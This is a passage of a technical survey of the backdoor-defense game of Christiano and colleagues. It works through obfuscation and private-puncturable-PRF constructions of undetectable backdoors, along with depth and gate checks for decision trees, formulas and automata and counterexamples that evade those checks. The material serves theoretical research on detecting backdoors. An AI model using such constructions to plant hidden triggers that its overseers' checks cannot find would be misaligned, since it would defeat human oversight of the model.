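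The construction needs these problems to be *subexponentially hard*. Roughly, this means that for some constant c > 0, solving an instance of size n takes more than 2^(n^c) steps. The obfuscator in Theorem 5.5 only needs to be secure against polynomial-time observers, because the proof uses iO only once. Some other applications have needed subexponential security from iO. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement for one of them, the obfuscation of programs with inputs of unlimited length.

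In October 2026, AI systems refuted a well-known hardness assumption that sounds similar to these. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that 3-SAT, satisfying a formula with three variables per clause, takes 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, with a proof in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI had announced a refutation a day earlier.

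The refutation means that no pseudorandom generator of this kind can be fully exponentially hard. Each output bit constrains a constant number of seed bits, so finding the seed amounts to solving a 3-SAT instance of size proportional to n. The new algorithms do this in 2^(o(n)) steps.

Jain and colleagues need only the weaker property of subexponential hardness, though. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applies a theorem behind the ETH refutation to a structured version of LWE. The theorem shrinks an exponent of N to about N/√(log N), which is about 324 when N = 1,024, ignoring constants. An attack would need an exponent below 32 to contradict hardness of 2^(√N), so this one is much too slow, and the gap widens as N grows. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is in any case just an exhaustive search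 on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a new attack on learning with errors that takes about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The divisor ln ln n is below 2 at n = 1,000 and doesn't reach 4 until n passes 10^23. This attack also leaves subexponential hardness intact, and Hu's result is for smaller moduli than Jain and colleagues use.

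### Defenders with quantum computers

A quantum computer could break one of the four assumptions, SXDH, in polynomial time, as Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in later work. So if the iO in Theorem 5.5 is based on these four assumptions, the theorem only rules out defenders that use classical computers.

Researchers have tried to build iO that resists quantum attacks, mostly from lattice problems such as LWE. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all current lattice-based candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions, and that many of these are known to be broken. They ask whether general iO can be built from LWE and an obfuscator that handles only pseudorandom functions. Such an obfuscator is very close to what the backdoor attack requires, since the attacker only obfuscates a pseudorandom function, with or without one altered value.

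One recent iO candidate, listed in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026), combines a new variant of LWE with the NTRU problem, which concerns lattices with extra algebraic structure. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm against some structured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm works when the algebraic structure is extremely large and of a certain common type, and that the security analysis of an NTRU-based signature standard may need to be revisited. The security analysis of the iO candidate may also need to be revisited, depending on the structure it uses.

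CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. Other findings in the same release strengthened the theoretical foundation of these systems. An attack on the defender that needed only ordinary LWE would therefore rest on a better-supported assumption than one that needs iO.

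### Hiding the trigger without an obfuscator

ARC notes in a footnote that a *private* puncturable pseudorandom function "might also suffice". The punctured key K{z} of such a function hides both z and the function's value at z, so no fast algorithm can tell which of two points a key was punctured at. *Private Puncturable PRFs From Standard Lattice Assumptions* (Boneh, Kim and Montgomery, 2017) constructs these functions from LWE and a related lattice problem that asks for a short integer solution to a linear equation.

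ARC gives no proof. No referee has checked the following argument, which suggests that the footnote is right.

An ordinary key may look different from a punctured one, so the defender could reject every punctured key. The attacker avoids this by using a punctured key for the original function too. Let the class consist of all functions with one output bit that punctured keys compute. The attacker makes D uniform, picks a key K and a random string z, and lets f be the function computed by K{z}, the key K punctured at z. When the attacker receives the trigger x*, it lets f* be the function computed by K{x*}.

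The clean pair is then a key punctured at z, together with an unrelated random input x. The backdoored pair is a key punctured at x*, together with x* itself. Distinguishing the pairs requires telling whether the key is punctured at the accompanying input or at some other random string, which privacy rules out. The two functions agree except at z and x*, and possibly on a negligible share of inputs where the lattice construction makes rounding errors.

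A punctured key still outputs some bit at its hidden point, but the attacker cannot control which bit. The missing value looks like a random bit to any fast algorithm, so f*(x*) differs from f(x*) for about half of all triggers x*. For the other half, the backdoor is not valid and the defender wins automatically.

The attack nevertheless does enough damage. Suppose the defender accepts clean pairs with probability a. By privacy, it accepts backdoored pairs with nearly the same probability. It also can't tell the valid backdoors from the invalid ones, because that would reveal the missing value, so it accepts a valid backdoor with probability close to a/2. Its overall chance of losing is therefore about

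½(1 − a) + ½ · a/2 = ½ − a/4,

which is at least ¼. No fast defender wins with probability noticeably above ¾, and a defender that always accepts reaches about that level. Efficient defendability requires confidence 1 − δ for every δ, so the class already fails the definition at δ = 0.2. Circuits can evaluate these functions with the key built in, so the same attack shows that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable.

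To bring the limit down to ½, as in Theorem 5.5, the attacker needs to choose the output at the hidden point. *Privately programmable* pseudorandom functions allow this, and cryptographers have also built them from LWE. The attacker programs f with a random bit at a random point, and f* with the value 1 − PRF_K(x*) at the trigger.

If this argument is correct, undefendable classes exist whenever LWE is hard, whether or not iO exists, and a quantum computer helps the defender only if it can solve LWE. The attacker benefits because the defender sees only one function, and hence only one key. For pseudorandom functions whose keys hide restrictions more general than a single missing point, security against someone who holds two keys would imply iO.

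The argument doesn't establish whether one-way functions alone would be enough. The keys of puncturable functions built from one-way functions reveal where the missing value is, so a defender could find the trigger by reading the key, as it did for the special-cased random functions.

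## Are decision trees easier to defend than to learn?

Decision trees are provably faster to defend than to learn when inputs are uniformly random. The defender only has to evaluate one tree on one input, and no learner is that fast. Whether any polynomial-time algorithm can learn small trees from uniform random examples is a separate question, still open as of December 2026.

In a *decision tree*, each internal node tests one of the n input bits and each leaf is labeled 0 or 1. Evaluation starts at the root and goes left if the tested bit is 0 and right if it is 1, until it reaches a leaf, whose label is the output. The size s of a tree is its number of leaves, which must be polynomial in n.

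An attacker can easily plant a backdoor in a decision tree. Suppose the original tree takes 100-bit inputs and has 512 leaves, all at depth 9. The attacker finds the leaf that the trigger reaches and replaces it with a chain of 25 more tests, each checking whether a bit not yet tested matches the trigger's. Inputs that fail a test keep the old label, and inputs that pass all 25 get the opposite one. The new tree has 537 leaves and differs from the old one on a 2^−34 fraction of inputs (about 6 × 10^−11). The attacker can do this for any trigger, so a defender who always accepts loses half of all rounds. But the trigger now reaches a leaf at depth 34, while all but one in 512 random inputs stop at depth 9.

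### Rejecting deep leaves

Christiano and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.1) that the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that x′ reaches. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits tested on the path to it, so a uniformly random input reaches a leaf at depth k with probability 2^−k. The defender evaluates f′ on x′ and rejects if the probability of the leaf it reaches is at most δ/s. This strategy uses no random examples and wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε < δ²/s².

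In the clean case, f has at most s leaves. A random input reaches each leaf that leads to rejection with probability at most δ/s, so it reaches one of them with probability at most δ.

In the backdoored case, f* need not be a patched copy of f. It can be any tree in the class. Suppose the trigger x* reaches a leaf at depth k in f and a leaf at depth k* in f*. An input reaches both of these leaves if it agrees with x* on the bits tested along the two paths. There are at most k + k* such bits, so this happens with probability at least 2^−(k+k*). On all of these inputs f has the value f(x*) and f* has the value f*(x*), and those values differ. A valid backdoor can change at most an ε share of inputs, so

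2^−(k+k*) ≤ ε.

The attacker chose f before the trigger was drawn, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the trigger's leaf in f has probability above δ/s. Dividing ε by that leaf's probability shows that the trigger's leaf in f* has probability below εs/δ. This is less than δ/s, so the defender rejects.

For s = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the threshold δ/s is 10^−5. This lies between 2^−16 and 2^−17, so the defender rejects an input if its leaf is at depth 17 or more. Because ε has to be below 10^−10, the depths of the trigger's leaves in f and f* must add up to at least 34. If the leaf in f is at depth 16 or less, the leaf in f* is at depth 18 or more.

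A defender with unlimited time could tolerate a larger ε. There are fewer than 2^9,640 trees with 1,000 leaves on 100 bits, so their VC dimension is below 9,640. The vote behind Theorem 4.1 then reaches 99% confidence for ε up to about 7 × 10^−8, roughly 700 times the largest ε the depth check tolerates.

### Inputs that are not uniform

The proof uses the assumption of uniform inputs to bound the overlap of the two leaves. Christiano and colleagues remark that this step requires at least a product distribution, in which the bits are independent but may be biased. The probability of the overlap is then at least the product of the two leaves' probabilities, whereas if the bits are correlated, both leaves can be common while their overlap is extremely rare.

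For example, suppose each input has 101 bits: a switch bit followed by ten groups of ten bits. The distribution D sets the switch to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the switch is 0, all the other bits are 1. If the switch is 1, each group has a single 1 in a random position. The original function f outputs the switch bit.

Suppose the trigger has switch 1. The attacker defines f* to output 0 if the bits at the positions of the trigger's ten 1s are all 1, and to output 1 otherwise. When the switch is 0, those ten bits are always 1, so f* agrees with f. When the switch is 1, they are all 1 only if every group matches the trigger, which has probability 10^−10. The two functions therefore disagree on a 5 × 10^−11 share of inputs, so f* is valid for some ε below 10^−10. Yet the trigger reaches a leaf of f* at depth 10 that more than half of all inputs also reach.

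The depth check wrongly accepts in a quarter of all rounds and so loses them. A defender who estimated the leaf's probability under D instead of using its depth would lose just as often. Using more groups makes the disagreement smaller, so the check still fails if the cap on ε is lowered to another inverse polynomial.

This attack defeats the check but doesn't show that trees can't be defended. Both functions are ORs of bits and negated bits, a class that fast algorithms can learn, so relearning and voting would catch the attack. Christiano and colleagues suspect that something like the depth check works for other piecewise constant functions, "perhaps even in the non-uniform setting". Such a check would have to use more than the leaf's probability.

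### How fast a learner could be

To compare the depth check with learning, Christiano and colleagues count one labelled example as about as much work as one evaluation of a tree. If the trees test the first nine bits and label the resulting 512 leaves arbitrarily, a learner can only guess the label of a leaf from which it has seen no example. It therefore needs about 2,000 examples to bring its average error down to 1%, while the depth check evaluates one tree once.

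But 2,000 examples is not many, so the difference so far is between a fast algorithm and a very fast one. A separation like the one in Conjecture 5.4 needs a class that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn.

The standard tree learner, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989, works for every distribution but takes longer than polynomial time. It uses the *rank* of a tree. A leaf has rank 0, and any other node has the larger of its children's ranks, or one more than that if the two are equal. A tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves, so a tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s. According to Servedio, the algorithm finds a tree of rank r that fits m examples in time of order m·(n+1)^(2r). For n = 100 and s = 1,000, the rank can be as high as 9, which gives about 10^36 steps per example. In general, the running time is n^(O(log s)).

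Two later results don't settle the uniform case, though they seem to come close. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) cites both. The first is a 2022 algorithm whose running time is almost polynomial, with an exponent that grows only like log log(s/η) for error η, but *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that it needs membership queries. The second is a 2023 lower bound that rules out fast algorithms that must output a small tree. It doesn't apply to PAC learners, which don't have to output one.

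### Functions of a few hidden bits

Learning decision trees from uniform random examples includes a well-known open problem, learning juntas. A *k-junta* is a function of n bits that depends on only k of them, and the learner doesn't know which. A tree can compute a k-junta by testing all k relevant bits, which takes at most 2^k leaves, or n leaves when k = log₂ n. If no fast algorithm can learn these (log₂ n)-juntas from uniform random examples, then trees are a natural class that is efficiently uniform-defendable but not efficiently uniform-PAC learnable.

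Trying every possible set of k relevant bits takes about n^k steps. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 2.6 × 10^23 sets. Looking for individual bits that correlate with the label is much quicker, but some juntas have none. For example, if the label is the parity of the k hidden bits, any k − 1 of them together carry no information about it. However, a learner can find the hidden bits of a parity by solving linear equations. Adding the AND of some other hidden bits to the parity, modulo 2, makes the equations non-linear, and the label still correlates only with large sets of bits.

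The best algorithms in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) take about n^(0.7k) and n^(0.6k) steps on uniform examples. The paper calls finding a substantially faster algorithm a major open problem. At k = log₂ n, both running times grow faster than any polynomial in n.

No family of results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* is about learning juntas or trees, but one slightly improves the running-time bound of the n^(0.6k) algorithm. That algorithm uses fast matrix multiplication, and its exponent is ωk/4, where multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N^ω steps. The collection includes a proof that ω is at most 9/4, which lowers the exponent to about 0.56k, though it still grows with k.

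Even if juntas are hard to learn from uniform inputs, a fast algorithm learns trees under most product distributions, according to a 2008 result of Kalai and Teng that Christiano and colleagues cite. Biased bits make learning easier because the parity of k biased bits correlates slightly with each of them. When k is log₂ n, a polynomial number of examples is enough to detect that correlation. The argument behind the depth check also works for product distributions, with the leaf's actual probability in place of 2^−depth. So trees are easy both to learn and to defend under most product distributions, and they could be easy to defend but hard to learn only under the uniform distribution and some special cases.

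### Hardness for arbitrary distributions

In November 2026, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) answered the question for arbitrary distributions, assuming that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard enough. Vardi proved that, under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn trees with at most n leaves. He developed the result with AI tools, mainly GPT-6 Astra. An earlier lower bound for juntas depends on a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of that hypothesis in October.

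The proof starts from a public-key encryption scheme based on learning with errors (LWE). Anyone can use the public key to encrypt random bits and so generate as many labelled examples as a learner needs. Each input is a ciphertext, its label is the bit that was encrypted, and the function to learn is decryption with the secret key. A learner that predicted the labels well would break the encryption.

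Ordinary decryption uses the whole ciphertext, so it isn't a junta. Vardi therefore lengthens the input by cutting the ciphertext into blocks and replacing each block with a table that lists its contribution to decryption for every possible value of the matching part of the key. Decryption now needs only one entry from each table, and the key determines which. Once the entries are rounded to save bits, decryption depends on few enough bits to be a small decision tree.

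Stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions about the hardness of LWE. To rule out polynomial-time learners, Vardi assumes that, for some fixed β between ½ and 1, no algorithm can distinguish LWE samples of dimension m from random ones in 2^(O(m^β)) steps. Under the stronger assumption that no algorithm can do so in 2^(o(m)) steps, learning trees with at most n leaves takes nearly as long as the 1989 algorithm does, with exponents that differ by at most a factor of order (log log n)². The stronger assumption is also riskier, because Hu's attack on LWE would contradict it if the attack worked for the modulus and error size that Vardi uses. The attack is too slow to contradict the weaker assumption.

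These hard inputs are far from uniform because all the entries in a table come from the same block of ciphertext. Vardi lists the case of uniform examples as an open question.

Decision trees are therefore not yet known to be both easy to defend and hard to learn under the same distribution. They have a proven defence under the uniform distribution, but nobody has shown that they are hard to learn there. They are hard to learn under arbitrary distributions if LWE is hard, but no efficient defence is known for that case, and the example with the switch bit defeats the depth check. An efficient defence for trees that worked under every distribution would, together with Vardi's theorem, give the natural class that Christiano and colleagues are looking for.

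### Defending by asking questions

Christiano and colleagues mention a slower way to defend trees under uniform inputs. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn trees with membership queries. The defender can answer these queries itself because it has the description of f′, so it can replace the PAC learner in the voting defence with this algorithm.

The learner looks for parities that correlate with the tree. The correlation of the tree f with the parity of a set of bits is the probability that the two agree minus the probability that they differ. For a tree with s leaves, the absolute values of all 2^n correlations add up to at most s. A learner that finds every parity whose correlation is at least η/s in absolute value can therefore combine them into a hypothesis with error at most about η.

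The learner can't test all 2^n parities, so it searches one bit at a time. At each stage it groups the parities by which of the first j bits they include and estimates the sum of the squared correlations in each group. It then discards the groups whose sum is too small for any correlation in them to be large. It estimates each sum by querying f at pairs of inputs that share their last n − j bits and are otherwise independent. Random examples almost never contain such pairs, so the learner needs queries.

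The two inputs in a pair are related, but each is uniformly random on its own, so the probability that f and f* disagree on it is at most ε. By the union bound, which doesn't require independence, the probability that they disagree on any of the q queries is at most qε. If they agree on all q queries, the learner gets the same answers from f* as it would from f and outputs the same hypothesis. The rest of the voting proof then works as it did for random examples.

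This also shows that trees are efficiently uniform-defendable, but it takes far more computation. For s = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, each vote needs an error of about 1/1,200, so the learner has to find correlations smaller than one in a million. Estimating their squares by straightforward sampling takes on the order of 10^24 queries, and ε has to be small enough that all of these queries probably miss the altered inputs.

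The paper doesn't state what conditions a query learner must meet for this defence to work. One sufficient condition is that each query, taken on its own, doesn't depend on x′ and is at most polynomially more likely than a random draw from D to land on any particular input. Without a condition of this kind, the attacker can hide changes at exactly the inputs the learner queries, so a class can be easy to learn with queries and still impossible to defend.

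No referee has checked the following example. Each polynomial-size circuit C from Theorem 5.5 defines a function that equals C except on inputs that begin with n/2 zeros. On those inputs, the function outputs one bit of C's description, and the remaining input bits determine which one. A learner with membership queries can query for each bit of the description, recover C, and so learn the whole function.

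Under the uniform distribution, only a 2^−(n/2) fraction of inputs are special. The attacker can replace C with the obfuscated backdoored circuit from the proof of Theorem 5.5. The new function, including its description, is still ε-valid for every inverse polynomial ε once n is large. Under the assumptions of that theorem, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Running the query learner doesn't help, because it only returns the description of the backdoored circuit, which the defender already has.

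## Can Boolean formulas or finite automata be defended efficiently?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an answer for Boolean formulas, but there are reasons to suspect that they can't be defended efficiently. Finite automata can be defended efficiently when inputs are uniformly random, if the proof below is correct. For other input distributions, the question is open for automata too.

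Christiano and colleagues name one candidate for a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. In Question 7.1, they ask whether, under reasonable hardness assumptions, Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, one of the few later papers to discuss the game, cites only their result on undefendable circuits.

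A *Boolean formula* is a circuit in which the output of each gate goes to only one other gate. Copying every shared gate turns a circuit of logarithmic depth into a formula of polynomial size, and a standard rebalancing method turns any such formula back into a circuit of logarithmic depth. Both translations are fast, so a defence for either class would work for the other.

Every small decision tree can be written as a small formula that checks whether the input reaches a leaf labelled 1. A defender could translate trees into formulas, so a defence for formulas would also protect trees under every distribution. By Vardi's theorem, trees are hard to learn if LWE is hard enough, and the same translation implies that formulas are then hard to learn too.

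### Cube roots and shallow circuits

The original evidence that formulas are hard to learn comes from Kearns and Valiant, whose argument Servedio describes. Let N be the product of two secret n-bit primes p and q, each leaving remainder 2 when divided by 3. Anyone can cube a number modulo N. To undo the cubing, one raises the result y to the power

d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3,

which is easy to compute from p and q. Without them, cryptographers assume that no fast algorithm finds cube roots modulo N with more than a negligible chance of success.

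As in Vardi's proof, a fast learner would break this assumption, because anyone can generate labelled examples. Someone who knows only N can pick random numbers x, compute y = x³ modulo N, and label each y with one bit of x. If they learned to predict each bit accurately enough, they could compute the cube root of a new y modulo N.

Raising y to the power d normally takes about 2n successive squarings, which seems to need circuit depth at least proportional to n. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by giving the function y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N, as input. The function then only has to multiply the ones that the binary digits of d select, which circuits of logarithmic depth can do. The longer input doesn't help a learner, since anyone who knows N can compute the squares from y.

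For example, take p = 5 and q = 11, so that N = 55 and d = 27. The cube of 2 is 8. Starting with 8 and squaring repeatedly modulo 55 gives 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the circuit multiplies 8, 9, 16 and 36, which gives 41,472, or 2 modulo 55. With 1,024-bit primes, the list of squares takes up about 4.2 million bits.

The distribution in this proof is far from uniform, because each number in the list is the square of the one before. But formulas are also hard to learn from uniform inputs. Servedio cites Naor and Reingold's result that circuits with five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions, if it is hard to factor products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Shallow circuits can compute majorities, so polynomial-size formulas can compute these functions too.

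### Why the defender has to read the formula

The defender can relearn a decision tree under uniform inputs with membership queries, but this doesn't work for Boolean formulas. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov proved that, under the assumptions Kearns and Valiant used, no fast algorithm can learn formulas even with queries. Their proof uses encryption schemes that stay secure even if an attacker can request the decryption of any strings before receiving the message it has to crack. A membership query to the decryption function is one of these requests.

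No fast defender can succeed only by running the formula on inputs of its choice, whether or not it tries to learn. No referee has checked the following argument. Let f be a pseudorandom function with a random key, and let f* be the same function with its value at the trigger flipped. A truly random function stays truly random when one value is flipped, so a fast defender that could tell f from f* by seeing only their values could also distinguish f from a truly random function.

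So a defence for formulas has to use how the formula is written. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses how the function computes its value on the given input, as the depth check for trees does.

### Would the obfuscation attack fit?

The attack that defeats every fast defender of general circuits uses an obfuscated pseudorandom function. For the same attack to work on formulas, the obfuscated circuit would need logarithmic depth. The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation requires the output to have polynomial size but doesn't limit its depth. Even an obfuscator designed for shallow circuits may output deep ones.

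The puncturable function is another obstacle. The usual tree construction goes down one level for each input bit, so a circuit of depth c·log₂ n could handle at most about c·log₂ n input bits. A trigger would then have probability at least about n^(−c), and the defender could choose a cap on ε that rules out such a trigger.

Logarithmic depth is a less strict requirement than it looks, though. (No referee has checked this argument either.) Suppose the attacker's circuits have depth (log₂ m)² on m-bit inputs. The attacker can again use only the first m bits of an n-bit input, with m = 2^√(log₂ n). The circuits then have depth log₂ n, and 2^−m is still smaller than any inverse polynomial in n. However, a defender who takes n^k steps takes 2^(k(log₂ m)²) steps in terms of m, which is more than polynomial in m. The construction must therefore be secure against defenders with that much time, and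 subexponential hardness is enough for that. The same calculation works for any fixed power of log₂ m.

This matters most for the attack that uses privately puncturable functions, because that attack needs no obfuscator. Formulas are not efficiently defendable if circuits of depth (log m)^c can evaluate such functions with the punctured key built in, the functions are secure against adversaries running in slightly more than polynomial time, and any rounding errors are rare enough to fit within ε. The known constructions rely on LWE, and lattice cryptography consists largely of matrix multiplication and rounding, which shallow circuits can perform. The conditions are therefore plausible, but someone would need to check them against a specific construction before treating Question 7.1 as settled.

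The argument is purely asymptotic. With the numbers above, hiding a 1,024-bit construction in a formula would take inputs of 2^100 bits.

### Looking for unlikely gate inputs

A natural mechanistic defence for formulas is to run f′ on x′, note which pair of bits each gate receives, and reject if any gate receives a pair that random inputs rarely produce there. The defender can estimate how often each pair occurs by running the formula on samples.

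The defender can easily control false alarms. A formula with s two-input gates has 4s combinations of a gate and a pair of input values. If the defender rejects only when it sees a combination whose probability is below δ/(4s), it rejects a clean function with probability at most δ. The check also catches the most obvious backdoor, a subformula that compares every bit of the input with the trigger, because the last gate of the comparison receives two 1s only on the trigger.

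Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to this check, found by Thomas Read. The original function is the AND of the last two bits, f = xₙxₙ₋₁. For n = 4, the backdoored formula is

f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means OR and writing two terms side by side means AND. The functions f and f* disagree only on the input 1110. The six gates of f* receive the following pairs on that input.

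| Gate | Pair on input 1110 | Chance of that pair on a random input |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| x₁ OR the result | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| that AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| OR of the last two results | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| that AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

Nothing in the table looks unusual, and every pair at every gate in the formula has probability at least 1/8. The same bound holds for every n, even though the trigger becomes exponentially rare as n grows.

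The formula works in stages, one for each of the bits x₂ to xₙ₋₁. When xₙ = 1, the value after the stage for xₖ is xₖ, which is 1 half the time. When xₙ = 0, it is the AND of x₁ to xₖ, which is almost never 1 for large k. The gates that detect the trigger also handle ordinary inputs with xₙ = 1, which make every pair of bits common.

Read's trigger is fixed, whereas the game draws one at random, but the attacker can adapt the formula to match the drawn trigger by negating some of the first n − 2 variables and, if necessary, swapping the last two. This works whenever exactly one of the trigger's last two bits is 1, which is half the time. The gate check therefore loses at least a quarter of all rounds under the uniform distribution.

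### What rewriting reveals

Multiplying out Read's formula for n = 4 gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The middle term is redundant, because x₄x₃ is 1 whenever it is, so

f* = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃.

The first term is the backdoor and the second is the original function. For general n, the backdoor term is x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁, which equals 1 on a random input with probability 2^−(n−1). For n = 20 that is about one in 524,000, so the gate check would now reject the trigger.

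Christiano and colleagues take this as a hint that a defence could rewrite the formula first. Multiplying out doesn't work in general, since a product of 50 brackets with two variables each expands to 2^50 terms. Rebalancing is always fast, and Question 7.1 is about shallow circuits. Rebalancing is therefore worth trying on Read's formula, which has depth close to 2n as written.

Rebalancing a formula F starts with choosing a subformula h of about half its size. F₁ and F₀ denote F with h replaced by 1 and by 0, respectively. Read's formula contains no negations, so F = (F₁ ∧ h) ∨ F₀, where ∧ means AND. If h is the value after one of the earlier stages, F₀ computes the original function, xₙxₙ₋₁. The OR gate therefore receives 1 from the left and 0 from the right only where f* and f disagree, and the check catches the trigger.

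But F = (F₁ ∧ h) ∨ (F₀ ∧ ¬h) is equally correct, where ¬ means NOT, and this version hides the backdoor again. When xₙ = 1, F₁ and F₀ are equal to each other and independent of h, and each is 1 half the time. Every pair that these gates receive on the trigger then has probability at least 1/8. Repeating the step inside h, F₁ and F₀ gives a formula of depth about 3·log₂ n with about 1.5n² leaves, and the bound of 1/8 holds at every gate. Read's idea thus defeats the check on shallow formulas too. (This extension is also unrefereed.)

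A defender who looked at pairs of wires anywhere in the formula would still notice that xₙ is 0 while the value of a long run of stages is 1. This check catches this family of backdoors, but an attacker who expected it could try to hide the correlation among three or more wires.

Unless P = NP, no fast method can rewrite every formula in a standard form that depends only on the function it computes. Such a method would reveal whether a formula is 0 on all inputs, and so solve the satisfiability problem. The defender doesn't need a method that strong, since it only has to explain the output on one input. But if privately puncturable functions can be computed by shallow circuits, every combination of rewriting and checking fails on some formulas.

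### Automata and repeated inputs

A *finite automaton* reads its input one bit at a time and is always in one of s states. A table gives the next state for each current state and bit read, and the final state determines the output. Kearns and Valiant showed that automata with polynomially many states are hard to learn from random examples, under assumptions like those for formulas.

This is surprising because a finite automaton reads its input only once and has little memory. The proof gets around this limitation by repeating the input. A formula with s leaves can be evaluated one leaf at a time, skipping any part whose value no longer matters, and the next leaf depends only on the current leaf and its value. An automaton that reads s copies of the input x in a row can therefore look up one leaf in each copy. It needs to store only its place in the formula and its place in the copy, which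 takes about 2sn states.

This translation also turns a defence for automata into one for formulas. Given a formula and an input, a defender could build the automaton, repeat the input s times, do the same with every sample from D, and run the defence for automata. An efficient defence for automata under every distribution would therefore give one for formulas, and hence for trees, so automata are at least as hard to defend in general as the other two classes.

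Unlike formulas, automata are easy to learn with queries. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm uses the fact that two beginnings of inputs lead to different states exactly when some ending gives them different outputs. It finds the states by joining beginnings to endings and asking for the value of each combination. It also needs counterexamples to its guesses, which random examples can supply. According to Servedio, it learns an automaton with s states in time polynomial in s and the length of the inputs.

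Angluin's algorithm may query strings that look nothing like a random input. Suppose D produces only strings made of repeated copies of a shorter string. Joining the beginning of one such string to the end of another usually gives a string whose copies don't match, which has probability zero under D. The attacker can change the function on these strings without using any of its allowance ε, so the voting argument that works for trees with queries fails here.

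Mismatched copies also explain why the hardness proof doesn't extend to learners with queries. Someone trying to break the encryption would have to answer the learner's queries about these strings. If the class can recognise and reject mismatched copies, the answer would always be 0. Angluin and Kharitonov note that a single automaton of polynomial size can't recognise them but an intersection of several automata can, and they prove that such intersections are hard to learn even with queries.

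### Automata with uniform inputs

When inputs are uniformly random, automata have a mechanistic defence similar to the depth check for trees. No referee has checked the proof.

For each k, the defender computes the probability that f′ is in each state after k random bits, which takes about 2ns additions in total. The defender then runs f′ on x′ and rejects if the automaton is ever in a state whose probability at that step is below τ = δ/(ns). There are at most ns step-state pairs, so in the clean case the defender wrongly rejects with probability at most δ.

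In the backdoored case, suppose the defender accepts, so that f* passes only through states of probability at least τ on the trigger.

1. Consider the random inputs whose first k bits take f* to the same state as the trigger's first k bits. They make up at least a τ share of all inputs, so f and f* disagree on at most an ε/τ share of them. Hence f has some state qₖ from which it gives the same output as f* on all but an ε/τ share of endings. For k = 0, this is the starting state of f.
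2. Let f read the trigger's next bit from qₖ. That at most doubles the share of endings on which it differs from f*. The state it reaches therefore agrees with qₖ₊₁ on all but a 3ε/τ share of endings.
3. Call two states of f *close* at a given step if they differ on at most a 3ε/τ share of endings. There are at most s²/2 pairs at each step, and the attacker fixed f before the trigger was drawn. The chance that any close pair differs on the trigger's actual ending is therefore at most 1.5ns²ε/τ.
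4. If no close pair differs there, replacing each state by the next qₖ₊₁ never changes the output of f on the trigger. The final state qₙ then gives f(x*). By step 1 it also gives f*(x*), so the two values are equal and the backdoor isn't valid.

The defender thus misses a valid backdoor with probability at most 1.5n²s³ε/δ, which is at most δ if ε ≤ 2δ²/(3n²s³). For n = 100, s = 200 and δ = 0.01, the threshold τ is 5 × 10^−7 and ε can be up to about 8 × 10^−16. If an automaton compares its input with the trigger bit by bit, the defender would catch it at the 21st bit.

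Automata are therefore efficiently uniform-defendable, without any examples or queries. They may be hard to learn from uniform examples, because an automaton with about 2n² states can compute any function of log₂ n hidden bits by storing the ones it has read. Decision trees are likewise efficiently uniform-defendable and possibly hard to learn from uniform examples.

The proof relies on the end of the input being independent of its beginning, so it extends to inputs whose bits are independent but biased, with slightly different constants. It doesn't extend to correlated bits. The switch-bit example that defeats the depth check for trees also defeats this check, since an automaton can discard the switch bit and track only whether the ten chosen bits have all been 1 so far, which is true for more than half of all inputs.

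## What stands in the way of an unconditional proof?

Any proof that a polynomially evaluatable class is easy to defend but hard to learn would also prove P ≠ NP. The fixed random table avoids this only because its functions are slow to compute. Even assuming P ≠ NP might not be enough, and the usual methods for deriving hardness from it face known obstacles when the task is learning.

### Learning when P = NP

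Suppose P = NP, and take any polynomially evaluatable class whose descriptions have R(n) bits. The learner draws

m = (1/η)(R(n)·ln 2 + ln(1/γ))

examples, rounded up. By the counting bound, which learning theorists call the Occam bound, any member of the class that fits them all will do, so the learner only has to find one.

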